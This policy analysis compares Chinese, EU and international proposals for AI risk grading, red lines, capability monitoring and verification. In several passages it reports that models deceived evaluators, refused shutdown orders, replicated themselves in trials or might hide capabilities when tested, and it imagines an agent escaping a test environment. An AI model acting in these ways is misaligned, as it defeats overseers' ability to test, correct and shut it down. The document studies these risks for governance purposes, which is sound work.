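A hypothetical case shows how these measures would work together. China and the United States have adopted every measure in the table. A criminal group in a country that has adopted none of them, and has signed no AI agreement, downloads a capable Chinese open-weight model, removes its safeguards, and runs it on its own computers. The group then uses the model to break into an American bank's systems and steal money.

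| Measure | Would it bind the group? |
|---|---|
| Common limits on model outputs | Hardly. The group removes the safeguards from its own copy. |
| Sharing information about malicious users | No, unless the group also tried a hosted chatbot. Nobody else sees prompts on its own computers. |
| Testing and phased release | Yes, but only if the developer finds the hacking ability and holds the weights back. |
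| Restrictions in the licence | No. People who rob banks will ignore a licence. |
| Records of redistribution | No, though they might help investigators identify the model. |
| Checks on cloud customers | No, because the group rents nothing. Sun's version also covers only customers who train models. |
| Export controls on models | No, if they exempt published weights, as the American rule did. |
| Common police and evidence procedures | Partly. China and the United States can help each other, but the suspects and their computers are elsewhere. |

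Only the decision about release could have stopped this group in advance, and that decision depends on which capabilities the developer treats as dangerous. A developer that followed Xiao's examples might well publish the model, because the capability the group needed was strong programming. To avoid that, the developer would have to treat hacking as a separate dangerous capability and test for it. Even then, phased release might only delay the theft, though the delay would give banks time to find and repair their weaknesses.

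The result changes if the group uses a chatbot on the developer's servers. The limits on outputs then apply to every request, the company can close the account, and the two countries have useful information to share. The group's obvious response is to switch to a downloaded model, so these measures would work best against people who lack the skill or equipment to run one. A group seeking a biological weapon would also need physical supplies, and screening by suppliers could stop it whichever model it used.

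In the original case, only the thieves' own government can arrest them. China and the United States can't oblige a third country to do so by agreeing with each other, which is one reason Zheng calls their cooperation necessary but "far from sufficient".

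## Shared rules: risk grades, red lines and mutual recognition

The bank robbery depended on whether the developer counted hacking as a dangerous capability. Each developer and each government now decides for itself which capabilities count as dangerous. The World Internet Conference (WIC) report of November 2025 contains the fullest Chinese-led plan for deciding this jointly.

### Five steps to a certificate that other countries accept

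The WIC's proposals are spread over several chapters and an appendix. Put in order, they make five steps:

1. Governments agree, through multilateral talks, how to sort AI risks into types and levels of severity.
2. Countries build common tools: open testing platforms, benchmark datasets and a library of assessment methods.
3. They regularly test the most capable models together and publish the results.
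4. The major economies start accepting each other's test results and certificates in high-risk fields.
5. International standards bodies review the rules on a fixed schedule.

For example, after step 4, a company that had its medical-imaging software tested in Shanghai could sell it in Brazil or France without repeating the tests. The WIC adds that aligned rules would prevent safety arbitrage.

Aviation is one of the WIC's models. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a country must recognise another's certificate of airworthiness if the rules behind it meet the common minimum standards. Recognition is nearly automatic because the minimum already exists. AI has no such minimum, so step 4 can't work until step 1 is complete. The WIC's contributors concede that countries interpret safety thresholds differently, and that this weakens the basis for mutual recognition. The Shanghai Academy of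 Social Sciences and its partner institutions similarly found broad agreement on principles but "highly fragmented" mechanisms.

The WIC justifies the fixed schedule on the grounds that governments negotiate over years while AI systems change monthly or even weekly, but it doesn't say how often reviews should happen. China has released a new version of its own framework, described below, every September since 2024, so one country can manage an annual review, though nearly 200 countries together would struggle to keep that pace.

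Risk grades would also determine who discusses each risk. Technical experts would handle routine risks, specialised international organisations would handle risks in their own sectors, and senior officials or national leaders would handle the most serious ones. This would give a government a reason to grade its own companies' systems leniently, since a high grade could put them on a summit agenda.

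### The nuclear scale as a model

For the common grades, the WIC points to the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced in 1990. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Experts rate an event by the harm to people and the environment, the loss of control over radiation inside the plant, and how many layers of protection failed. Three Mile Island was rated 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were rated 7.

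INES is attractive because it lets a foreign government see quickly how serious an event is. But it rates events rather than reactors, whereas the WIC wants countries to coordinate how they classify AI risks, which means grading systems before anything goes wrong. INES is therefore a good model for reporting AI incidents but a poor one for licensing AI products.

It would need adapting even for incidents. Radiation has units, but no common unit covers a stolen bank balance, a faked election video and a death caused by wrong medical advice. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. The WIC's 2025 report gives more than 7,900 documented incidents by 2024, far above the figure in its 2026 report. Both figures come from the same OECD monitor, so they probably count different things.

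The third INES criterion, failed layers of protection, could transfer quite well to AI because it allows near misses to be rated. An AI system's escape from a test environment could be rated higher if only one safeguard was left to stop it than if several were. But investigators would have to know which safeguards existed, and developers don't usually publish that.

INES also relies on the country where the event happened to rate it. Japan first rated Fukushima 4, then 5, and raised it to 7 a month after the earthquake. Japan was relatively open, and its scientists could measure the radiation. A government that wanted to protect a national AI champion would find it much easier to keep the rating at 4.

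### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

China already has a domestic version of step 1. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, a second in September 2025 and a third on 14 September 2026. The framework is non-binding guidance. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees the work.

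TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) sorts risks into two classes. Inherent risks come from the technology itself: opaque or biased algorithms, poisoned or leaked data, and insecure systems. Application risks come from how people use it, and are divided into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. The cognitive group covers personalised feeds that narrow what people see, and "cognitive warfare". The ethical group includes AI that tries to seize control from humans. TC260 also called for graded management, with tests matched to risk levels and registration for systems above "a certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity, but it named no levels and gave no number for the threshold.

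According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, an account by a European standards office in China, Version 2.0 added five risk levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. A system's grade depends on what people use it for, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. TC260 also added a third class of risks, called "derivative" risks, such as job losses, energy use and damage to education.

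Sheehan and Singer (2025) call the grading scheme "relatively high-level" in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. Its drafters leave each sector's regulators to adapt it, so finance and health regulators could weigh the same three factors differently. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal grading standard.

Version 3.0 keeps the five levels. It was a response to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and robots. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* ("China's chilling AI risk warning: what should we do?"), a Korean commentary, describes an appendix whose rules for agents resemble personnel management. Each agent gets its own identity and the minimum of permissions, a person approves high-risk operations, and the operator withdraws the agent's credentials when the agent is taken out of service.

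Both regulators and the companies they regulate help draft the framework. The national computer emergency team organised version 2.0, and its acknowledgments name Alibaba and Huawei alongside leading laboratories and universities. For version 3.0, TC260 brought in the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the regulator's own data and technology centre, research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released"). OhmyNews counts 26 organisations. Scholars therefore take part in the drafting, though the newsletter Geopolitechs says in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* that many academic debates have had little influence on policy.

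The framework is voluntary, but parts of it become law. Sheehan and Singer trace the path from version 1.0 in September 2024, through a draft plan of technical standards four months later, to binding rules on labelling AI content in September 2025. Rules on agents may follow the same path. In July 2026 China's standards authority commissioned a mandatory standard on the safety of agent applications, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from a national research centre on industrial cybersecurity.

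### Labels and a cross-border tracing database

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025, along with a mandatory technical standard. They require explicit labels that people can see or hear, such as a caption on a video or a spoken notice. They also require implicit labels, which are hidden in the file's metadata and record that AI made the content, which company provided the service and a reference number.

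Platforms must check content for the implicit label. If they find it, they tell users that the content is AI-generated. If the label is missing but the uploader says they used AI, platforms mark the content as possibly AI-generated. If platforms detect only traces of AI generation, they mark it as suspected AI-generated content. The rules also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels.

The WIC describes these rules as a practical foundation for an international system. It wants standards bodies to align watermarks and other authentication methods, and then to build a shared database for tracing AI content across borders. For example, if a fake video of a bank director circulated in Kenya, a platform there would read the hidden label and look up its reference number in the database to find the company whose service made the video. Kenyan police could then ask that company for the customer's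 account.

The WIC doesn't explain who would run the database or who could search it. Filming a screen or converting a file may also remove a label's metadata, though a watermark embedded in the image can survive longer. Someone running an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out both. The system would catch careless fraudsters and ordinary users much more often than professionals.

European labels don't fit a shared tracing database well either. The EU's transparency rules, which took effect on 2 August 2026, require providers to mark AI output in a form machines can detect. But the law itself does not require the mark to identify the provider or carry a reference number, which the database would need. Adding that information calls for caution, because a search that finds a fraudster would also find whoever made a satirical clip about a president. The database would need rules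 about which crimes justify a search, and the WIC proposes none.

### The Beijing red lines

Red lines would sit above any scale of grades. The best-known ones with Chinese support come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists. Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin, who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), started the series in October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed that no AI system should:

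- be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
- be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of these lines.

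The signatories included all four founders, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Xue Lan and Zhang Hongjiang, who had led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They signed as individuals, so their signatures do not commit any government or company.

Three of the five red lines forbid an ability, while the one on power forbids conduct. A regulator can look for an ability before a system is released, but it may have to wait until the system acts to find forbidden conduct. Forbidding an ability is also much stricter, since a system that can attack a bank has crossed the line even if it never attacks one.

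A test soon showed how much the red line on copying depends on its wording. In December 2024 Pan Xudong and colleagues at Fudan University reported that agents running on two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had made working copies of themselves in five and nine out of ten trials respectively, and announced that AI had passed the red line. But the researchers had told the agents to replicate, which is arguably human approval, although nobody helped during the trials. Copying a file to another computer is also fairly easy for software. If the danger is a system that spreads against its owner's wishes, the trials tested only part of it.

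Weng Chunlu of the Central Party School approaches the same problem from Chinese security doctrine, where officials speak of bottom lines. Weng (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From second-order control to fourth-order avoidance"), starts from the possibility of an AI "Chernobyl". He argues that existing work treats AI as an ordinary social risk, and calls for safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup protections. These proposals are closer to engineering than the Beijing list is.

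The scientists issued a statement on emergencies in Venice in September 2024 and met again in Shanghai in July 2025. In London in April 2026 they warned that within a year non-state actors with limited technical skill could master some of the cyberattack methods states use, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society"). The idea of red lines has spread more widely than the five specific lines. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026.

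### How the European rules differ

The EU's AI Act has four risk tiers, and each brings legal duties. The Act bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, such as software for hiring, credit or border control, need risk management, documentation and human oversight. People using limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, must be told that they are dealing with a machine. Everything else is minimal risk. The law firm DLA Piper noted in *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) that China's first framework only categorised risks and set no levels. Version 2.0 added levels, but a Chinese grade still carries no legal duty until a regulator or a mandatory standard attaches one.

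The Act mainly regulates systems according to their purpose. That works badly for a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose, so the EU added a separate set of rules for these models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Chinese idea of registering systems above a threshold is similar but does not specify a number.

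A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. It covers four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Developers assess these risks themselves and don't receive a grade from the EU. In the specimen company policy *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a company analyses each risk and then the overall risk, and decides whether they are acceptable. Most large developers do this with capability thresholds in their own safety policies.

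Some Chinese legal scholars have wanted to borrow from the EU's AI Act. *人工智能去风险原则下的分级治理* (2024) ("Tiered governance of AI under the risk-reduction principle") praises the Act's graded duties and says China has no detailed rules of its own. It recommends a dedicated AI law, with duties in proportion to risk and "regulatory sandboxes" where companies may experiment with some legal protection. According to OhmyNews, version 3.0 of the framework includes such sandboxes, and in July 2026 the state planning agency promised to speed up work on an AI law.

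### One agent, three grades

The table grades a hypothetical AI agent in three situations. The agent searches large programs for unknown flaws and can write the code to exploit them. It runs on a model above the EU's computing threshold, and its makers intend it for defence. China wants tools of this kind. Zerkalo.az, an Azerbaijani news site, reports that 251 teams entered national trials in which AI searched for flaws and detected attacks. The Chinese and INES-type grades are estimates, since no sector regulator has published a rule for this case and no INES for AI exists.

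| Situation | Chinese framework | EU rules | INES-type scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A security company uses the agent on clients' software, and a person approves each attack | Level 3 or 4 of 5: high intelligence and sensitive use, but small scale | Minimal risk for the agent; systemic-risk duties for the model | No rating, because nothing has happened |
| The developer publishes the agent and the model's weights | Level 4 or 5, because anyone can use it | Unchanged | No rating |
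| During a test the agent breaks into an outside company, and staff stop it before it does damage | Unchanged until someone reassesses it | Unchanged, though the developer may have to report it | Level 2 or 3 of 7 |

Only the Chinese grade changes when the developer publishes the agent, because scale is one of its three factors. This change matches the danger, since an attacker can now remove the human approval step. The European grade for the agent looks oddly low. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include security testing, and under its preamble, components used only for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure. The EU instead addresses the risk through the model. On the INES-type scale, neither the agent's ability nor its release affects the grade until the agent breaks into something.

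The Beijing red lines lead to a fourth answer, which is to forbid the agent in all three situations if it could carry out a damaging attack by itself. The human approval that TC260 wants for high-risk operations would not lift the ban, because it limits what the agent does but not what it can do.

A regulator in Paris can't simply convert the grades, for instance by treating level 4 as "high risk", because they describe different things. The Chinese grade describes a system in a particular use, the European systemic-risk label describes a model, and an INES rating would describe an event. A Chinese certificate grading the agent level 3 in a bank's security department would be accurate, but the Paris regulator couldn't use it to judge whether the model's cyber risk is acceptable. Likewise, a Chinese bank regulator couldn't tell from a European file on the model whether the agent has suitable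 permissions.

The EU's AI Act allows testing bodies outside the EU to certify high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU. But this agent isn't high-risk, and developers of general-purpose models assess them under the EU's supervision without obtaining a certificate. So this route to recognition isn't available for the kind of system that most worries the scientists at IDAIS.

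Accepting another country's test results would be easier than accepting its grades. Laboratories in both places could give the agent the same programs with hidden flaws, the same tools and the same time, and record how many flaws it found and exploited. Each regulator could then use the result in its own grading system. The WIC mentions test results and certificates together, but countries could accept each other's test results for years without accepting each other's certificates.

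### Political content and other objections

The most serious objection is that Chinese safety grading also covers politics. The first version of the framework lists threats to "ideological security" among the risks of AI-generated content. Sheehan and Singer describe control of politically sensitive content as the "core driver" of China's binding AI rules so far, and expect that to continue. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, lists content that violates "core socialist values" first among its risks. A European regulator who accepted a certificate under that standard would also be endorsing a test of whether a chatbot avoids forbidden opinions.

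The Shanghai Academy's report offers a reply to this objection when it complains that developed countries "link AI with freedom, democracy, human rights, and other issues". On this view, every country's rules carry its politics. The EU's do, since its Act protects fundamental rights and democracy. But the objection is about incompatible requirements as well as unwelcome ones, because a system that passes the Chinese test by refusing to discuss a massacre might do worse under European rules on rights, and one that discusses it freely would fail in China.

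Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, told China Daily that version 2.0 brings China closer to international norms, citing trustworthy AI and content labelling. He has a point about weapons and loss of control, where the Chinese and European lists now overlap heavily, but he didn't address censorship in his reply.

Countries could avoid much of the problem by recognising only the results of cyber and biological tests, since the framework lists political content separately from cyberattacks and weapons. A single grade from 1 to 5 wouldn't allow this, because other countries couldn't tell whether a chatbot got a 4 for helping with toxins or for producing content that offends the party, so Chinese laboratories would have to publish separate results for each risk.

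American officials may also object to what the framework says about export controls. According to OhmyNews, version 3.0 classes supply disruption caused by other countries' export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI, and its principles for trustworthy AI include a country's right not to be forced to take sides. Version 1.0 already blamed "certain countries" for export restrictions. None of this is directly part of the three grading factors, but Washington could not endorse the whole framework without accepting a criticism of its own policy.

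It is also unclear whether China intends the framework as the basis of an agreement. Sheehan and Singer concluded in 2025 that it was mainly for domestic regulators and companies. They noted that Beijing had launched it at a Chinese cybersecurity event rather than wait a week for the UN General Assembly. The foreign ministry has since used it more abroad. According to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), the ministry's spokesman cited version 3.0 the day after its release, when reporters asked about American researchers' warnings. A July 2026 issue of the same weekly digest reports a new Chinese plan for AI cooperation that lists joint work on rules and standards among its eight actions.

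Domestic enforcement is also a weakness. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubted whether China could enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard, given the "cutthroat competition" among its AI companies. Sheehan and Singer found in 2025 that China's testing of frontier risks lagged behind America's. Before relying on a laboratory's results, foreign regulators would want evidence that it sometimes fails products.

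Test results can also be misleading. Version 3.0 analyses cases in which models deceived their evaluators and refused orders to shut down. If an agent can tell that it is being tested and hide its skill, laboratories in Beijing and Brussels could get matching results that are both too low.

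## Monitoring AI capabilities and verifying commitments

Testers can miss a dangerous capability even when the model isn't hiding it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and most risk evaluations tend to understate the worst case. A test can therefore give good evidence that a model is dangerous but only weak evidence that it is safe. Chinese proposals for international monitoring depend heavily on such tests because the main alternative, counting incidents, reveals a danger only after something has gone wrong.

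### The proposed monitoring network

In November 2025 the WIC proposed a cross-border network to track what the most capable models can do. Companies and research institutions would disclose the capabilities of their newest models and any safety incidents. Laboratories in different countries would regularly test the models together, using shared platforms and common risk indicators, and publish the results. Experts would use this information to identify new risks and warn governments.

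It is unclear whether disclosure would be voluntary. One chapter refers to "proactive disclosure", while another would require companies to carry out standard risk assessments and share information when they develop models, allocate computing power and use data. Under a voluntary system, a company that discovers an embarrassing capability could keep quiet. A compulsory system would need a law in each country and a way to decide which companies it covers. The WIC's 2026 report defines frontier AI by capability and deliberately sets no threshold for computing power. That definition makes sense for scholars, but a regulator using it couldn't tell which companies had to report until somebody had tested their models.

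The WIC also doesn't name a publisher. It places the network "within multilateral frameworks like the United Nations" and suggests that the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could support an early-warning system. But the General Assembly created that panel to summarise existing research, normally in one report a year. Some other body would have to run the tests, and companies would have to trust it with unreleased models.

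The plan also gives no number that would trigger a warning. The WIC's 2026 paper comes closer. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set capability thresholds in advance, and keep the ability to roll a system back or shut it down, but it doesn't suggest any thresholds. A usable rule might require the network to tell every member's health ministry within two days if any model beats human experts at correcting laboratory protocols. This rule would have applied in 2025, when Chinese testers reported four models that did so.

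### What the plan borrows from the UN climate panel

The WIC cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a precedent for several parts of its plan, and wants to copy the panel's data sharing, forecasting, regular updates, and practice of linking scientific assessment to policy. Hundreds of scientists review the published research for the IPCC and write an assessment. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which makes it awkward for them to dispute the findings later.

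The IPCC is a better model for summarising evidence about AI than for monitoring it. The IPCC relies on climate measurements from weather services, satellites and research stations, and scientists can compare readings from many independent sources. Much of the evidence about AI capabilities, however, belongs to the companies that build the models. An AI panel could review published tests, but it would lack comparable independent measurements unless governments set up their own testing or companies opened their systems.

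The IPCC is also too slow for AI. It publishes full assessments every five to seven years, but AI systems can change within weeks. Line-by-line approval would cause more trouble, because a report on AI capabilities has to discuss particular companies' products. Beijing or Washington could object to sentences about their own companies, such as DeepSeek or OpenAI.

Bengio's annual report, which Xiao Qian used for her evidence on misuse, avoids some of these problems. More than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition, and its advisory panel had nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, according to the release for the International AI Safety Report (2026). Chinese specialists also contribute, including Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Governments do not approve the text line by line, so the experts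 can work faster, but no government has committed itself to the findings. An annual report is also too slow to serve as an alarm. For faster warnings, the WIC takes the reporting of epidemics and nuclear accidents as its model.

### Concordia AI's risk monitoring platform

Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is the closest thing in China to a working monitoring prototype. It tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. Concordia published the platform's first quarterly results in 2025 and summarised them in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*.

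Concordia tests each model on existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Some measure capability, such as whether the model can exploit a software flaw, and others measure safety, such as how often it refuses a harmful request. Concordia combines the results into a Risk Index for each domain, on which capable models with weak safeguards score worst.

Over the year, the highest score any model reached on Concordia's Risk Index rose 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biological risks, 17 per cent for chemical risks and 50 per cent for loss of control. A 50 per cent rise in the index doesn't mean that humans became 50 per cent more likely to lose control of AI.

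| Benchmark | What it tests | Result in the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | Best score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval 2 | Exploiting software flaws | Best score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | Hacking exercises | Best score rose from 25 to 40 |
| BioLP-Bench | Correcting biological laboratory protocols | Four models beat human experts |
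| LAB-Bench, cloning | Planning gene-cloning experiments | Two models beat human experts |
| LAB-Bench, sequences | Understanding DNA and protein sequences | Best model 71.5, humans 79 |
| SciKnowEval | Refusing harmful biology requests | 40% of models refused more than 80% of them |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology requests | 15% of models refused more than 80% of them |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refusing harmful chemistry requests | 30% of models refused more than 80% of them |
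| StrongReject | Resisting 31 ways of tricking a model past its safeguards | 40% of models scored above 80 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80, and 30% of models scored below 50 |

Concordia found that the GPT and Claude families kept a low Risk Index in every domain. The index for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in cyber, biological and chemical risks. It rose sharply in loss of control for Grok, from the American company xAI, and steeply in biological risks for Tencent's Hunyuan. These findings add to Concordia's credibility, because it is a Chinese organisation and it published results in which the most consistently safe models were American and a large Chinese company did badly.

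The two biology refusal tests show how hard it would be to set an international threshold. If regulators required a model to refuse 80 per cent of harmful biology requests, 40 per cent of the models would pass on SciKnowEval but only 15 per cent on SOSBench-Bio. The choice of benchmark would affect the outcome as much as the choice of threshold. The WIC makes the same point more generally in its 2026 report, so it wants countries to exchange methods and test together first, and to consider accepting each other's results only later.

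The index's treatment of open-weight models is also a problem. Concordia found that they were generally on a par with closed models in capability and safety, except in biology, where they scored notably lower. But a safety score measures refusals while the safeguards are in place, and anyone who downloads a model can remove them. If the Qwen and DeepSeek scores fell because newer versions refuse more often, the improvement reduces misuse by ordinary users but does little to stop a determined attacker. The WIC recommends reporting a model's underlying harmful capabilities separately from the risk that remains after safeguards. Warnings about open-weight models should depend on the underlying capabilities.

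Some benchmarks may also miss the next dangerous jump in capability because models already score near the maximum. A model that scores 91.7 on a test of software exploitation, for example, can hardly improve further. Because the benchmarks are public, some models' training data may have included the questions. The 2025 figures are also already old. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform in Shanghai on 19 July 2026 and announced in the headline of its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold".

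Outsiders could repeat most of this work, since the benchmarks are available and anyone can get access to most of the models, but Concordia's summary doesn't mention anybody doing so. The best comparison is with the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which uses its own tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts in troubleshooting laboratory work. Models also began to complete expert-level cyber tasks in 2025, having managed only apprentice-level ones in 2023. Both organisations therefore see rapid growth in the same two fields, which supports Concordia's general picture but not its scores for particular models.

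Concordia describes itself as an independent social enterprise, but it also works with developers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to manage the risks of open-weight models. Its contributors are five people from Concordia and three from Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases such models. Working with Z.AI probably teaches Concordia a lot about how developers work. But an international network that used Concordia's scores would need to know about such ties, and somebody else should check the results for developers it works with.

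### Tests by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Beijing-AISI

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has come closer to defining a warning. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) sets two lines for each risk. Crossing the yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, while crossing the red line means stopping development or deployment. Concordia ran the biological and chemical tests.

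None of the models crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models crossed it for self-replication or strategic deception. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory couldn't rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line.

These results look more reassuring than Concordia's from the same year, but the two are compatible. Concordia reported how fast the cyber risk was rising, while the laboratory reported that it was still below a certain threshold. The laboratory's verdict on self-replication is harder to reconcile with that of Pan Xudong's team at Fudan University, also in Shanghai, which had announced seven months earlier that two open-weight models had already crossed the red line. The two groups drew the line in different places,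 so in an international network only one of them would have raised an alarm.

The laboratory updated its work in February 2026 with version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. This edition covers cyber offence, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, and no longer lists biological and chemical risks. It adds harder cyberattack scenarios and tests in which one language model tries to persuade another. It also examines "mis-evolution", in which an agent that adds to its own memory and tools gradually becomes less safe. These changes respond to new kinds of system, but they make trends difficult to follow because the editions do not measure all the same things.

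Beijing-AISI published its own test suite, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the same month. The paper combines an evaluation with a governance proposal. Nearly all the team belong to Beijing-AISI, and many also work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Three of them, Zeng Yi, Lu Enmeng and Fan Jinyu, also helped write the WIC's 2025 report, which calls for shared testing platforms and benchmark datasets. They may well be the right people to build these platforms and datasets, but foreign laboratories would still want a say in choosing the tests, particularly because Chinese safety testing often includes political content.

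### What incident counts can show

The WIC supports its case for a network by reporting that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. More than 60 per cent involved robustness and digital security, human rights and privacy, or transparency and accountability. The WIC took these figures from a separate index that had analysed data from the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor.

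The WIC's 2026 report, using the same monitor, gives only about 2,700 incidents and hazards for 2024. The larger figure may be a running total and the smaller one a count for a single year. If so, the twentyfold increase overstates the growth, because a running total can only go up. The 2025 report doesn't specify whether the larger figure is cumulative or annual.

The monitor collects its cases from news articles. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that existing incident databases share this limitation, and that information about incidents that never become public may be crucial for estimating risk. If an agent broke out of a company's test environment and an engineer shut it down before it reached another network, the case would be valuable to a warning system, but the monitor would miss it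 unless somebody told a journalist.

The incident count also doesn't account for how much people use AI. The WIC notes that ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of monthly users within about two months of its launch in late 2022. If people used AI a hundred times more in 2024 than in 2019 and incidents rose twentyfold, each use would have become safer on average. Nobody can tell from the count alone whether this happened. Countries with a small or tightly controlled press will also tend to be underrepresented.

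News counts show what kinds of harm are reaching the public, and a single well-documented case can prove that a harm is possible. A researcher could use the monitor to find reported cases of voice-cloning fraud and study how the criminals worked. But the totals are poor evidence of how quickly AI is becoming more dangerous, and they are no basis for a trigger.

### Three levels of verification

Monitoring alone can't show that a company or a state is keeping a promise. The WIC addressed verification in November 2026, reasoning that companies know the most about their own models and that outsiders can't easily tell from their statements whether their safeguards are in place. It proposes three levels of checking.

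**Review of commitments.** Reviewers read a company's safety commitments and its compliance records. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers the commitments, scoring companies' published safety policies against weighted criteria. One developer got 31 per cent for risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a harm could happen. It had explained the steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, but the reviewers marked it down for calling loss-of-control scenarios too speculative to specify.

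Reviewing a company's written policy costs little and needs no access to the model. It can also reveal unfulfilled promises, as when AI Frontiers found that the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not met them. However, a company could write an excellent policy and ignore it. The WIC therefore wants reviewers to see compliance records as well, although a company can falsify those.

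**Verification of behaviour.** Testers give the model or the whole system tasks to check whether it behaves as promised. Concordia does the same work, but here the testers have a specific claim to check. The WIC wants each verification record to include the commitment, who did the testing and what it covered, the risks found, the measures taken, the remaining risks and the date of the next review. Testers would test again after every major update and after any correction.

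The main difficulty with verification is that a company could give testers a safer model than the one its customers use. This could happen unintentionally if engineers change the model after the test. The model might also behave well because it detects that it is being tested.

**Technical verification.** The WIC suggests that countries explore hardware attestation and privacy-preserving audits but doesn't elaborate on either. In hardware attestation, the manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip. The chip uses the key to sign a statement about the software it is running, often a short code computed from the model's file. Changing the file changes the code. An outsider checks the signature and compares the code with that of the tested model. If the codes match, the company is running the model that passed testing.

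A privacy-preserving audit lets an auditor check a claim without seeing the confidential material behind it. For instance, a company might prove mathematically that a particular model produced a set of test answers, without revealing the model's weights. Such proofs are practical for small models, but for the largest ones they still take far more computing than running the model.

The levels work best in combination. If a Chinese company promises that its hosted chatbot will refuse to help with biological weapons, a review can confirm that the promise exists and that staff ran the tests they said they would. Behavioural testing can show that the model refuses, for example, 95 per cent of such requests, and attestation can show that customers get the tested model. But the attestation system has to cover the right chips, and inspectors cannot use it to detect a second data centre that the company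 never declared.

Attestation also requires trust in the chip's maker. An American inspector might hesitate to rely on a key Huawei installed, and a Chinese inspector might doubt one from Nvidia. Huawei contributed to the WIC's 2026 report, so at least one company that could build such chips has taken part in the discussion.

The WIC's 2025 report proposes assessing countries' compliance continuously and linking the results to their international reputation. Reputational damage from failing a check would be a mild penalty for a government that thinks it is winning a technological race.

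### Whether China's promises can be verified

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said in September 2026 that Washington couldn't check whether China was honouring any AI commitment, whereas it could check the Soviet Union's nuclear commitments. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). A social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked on its own companies.

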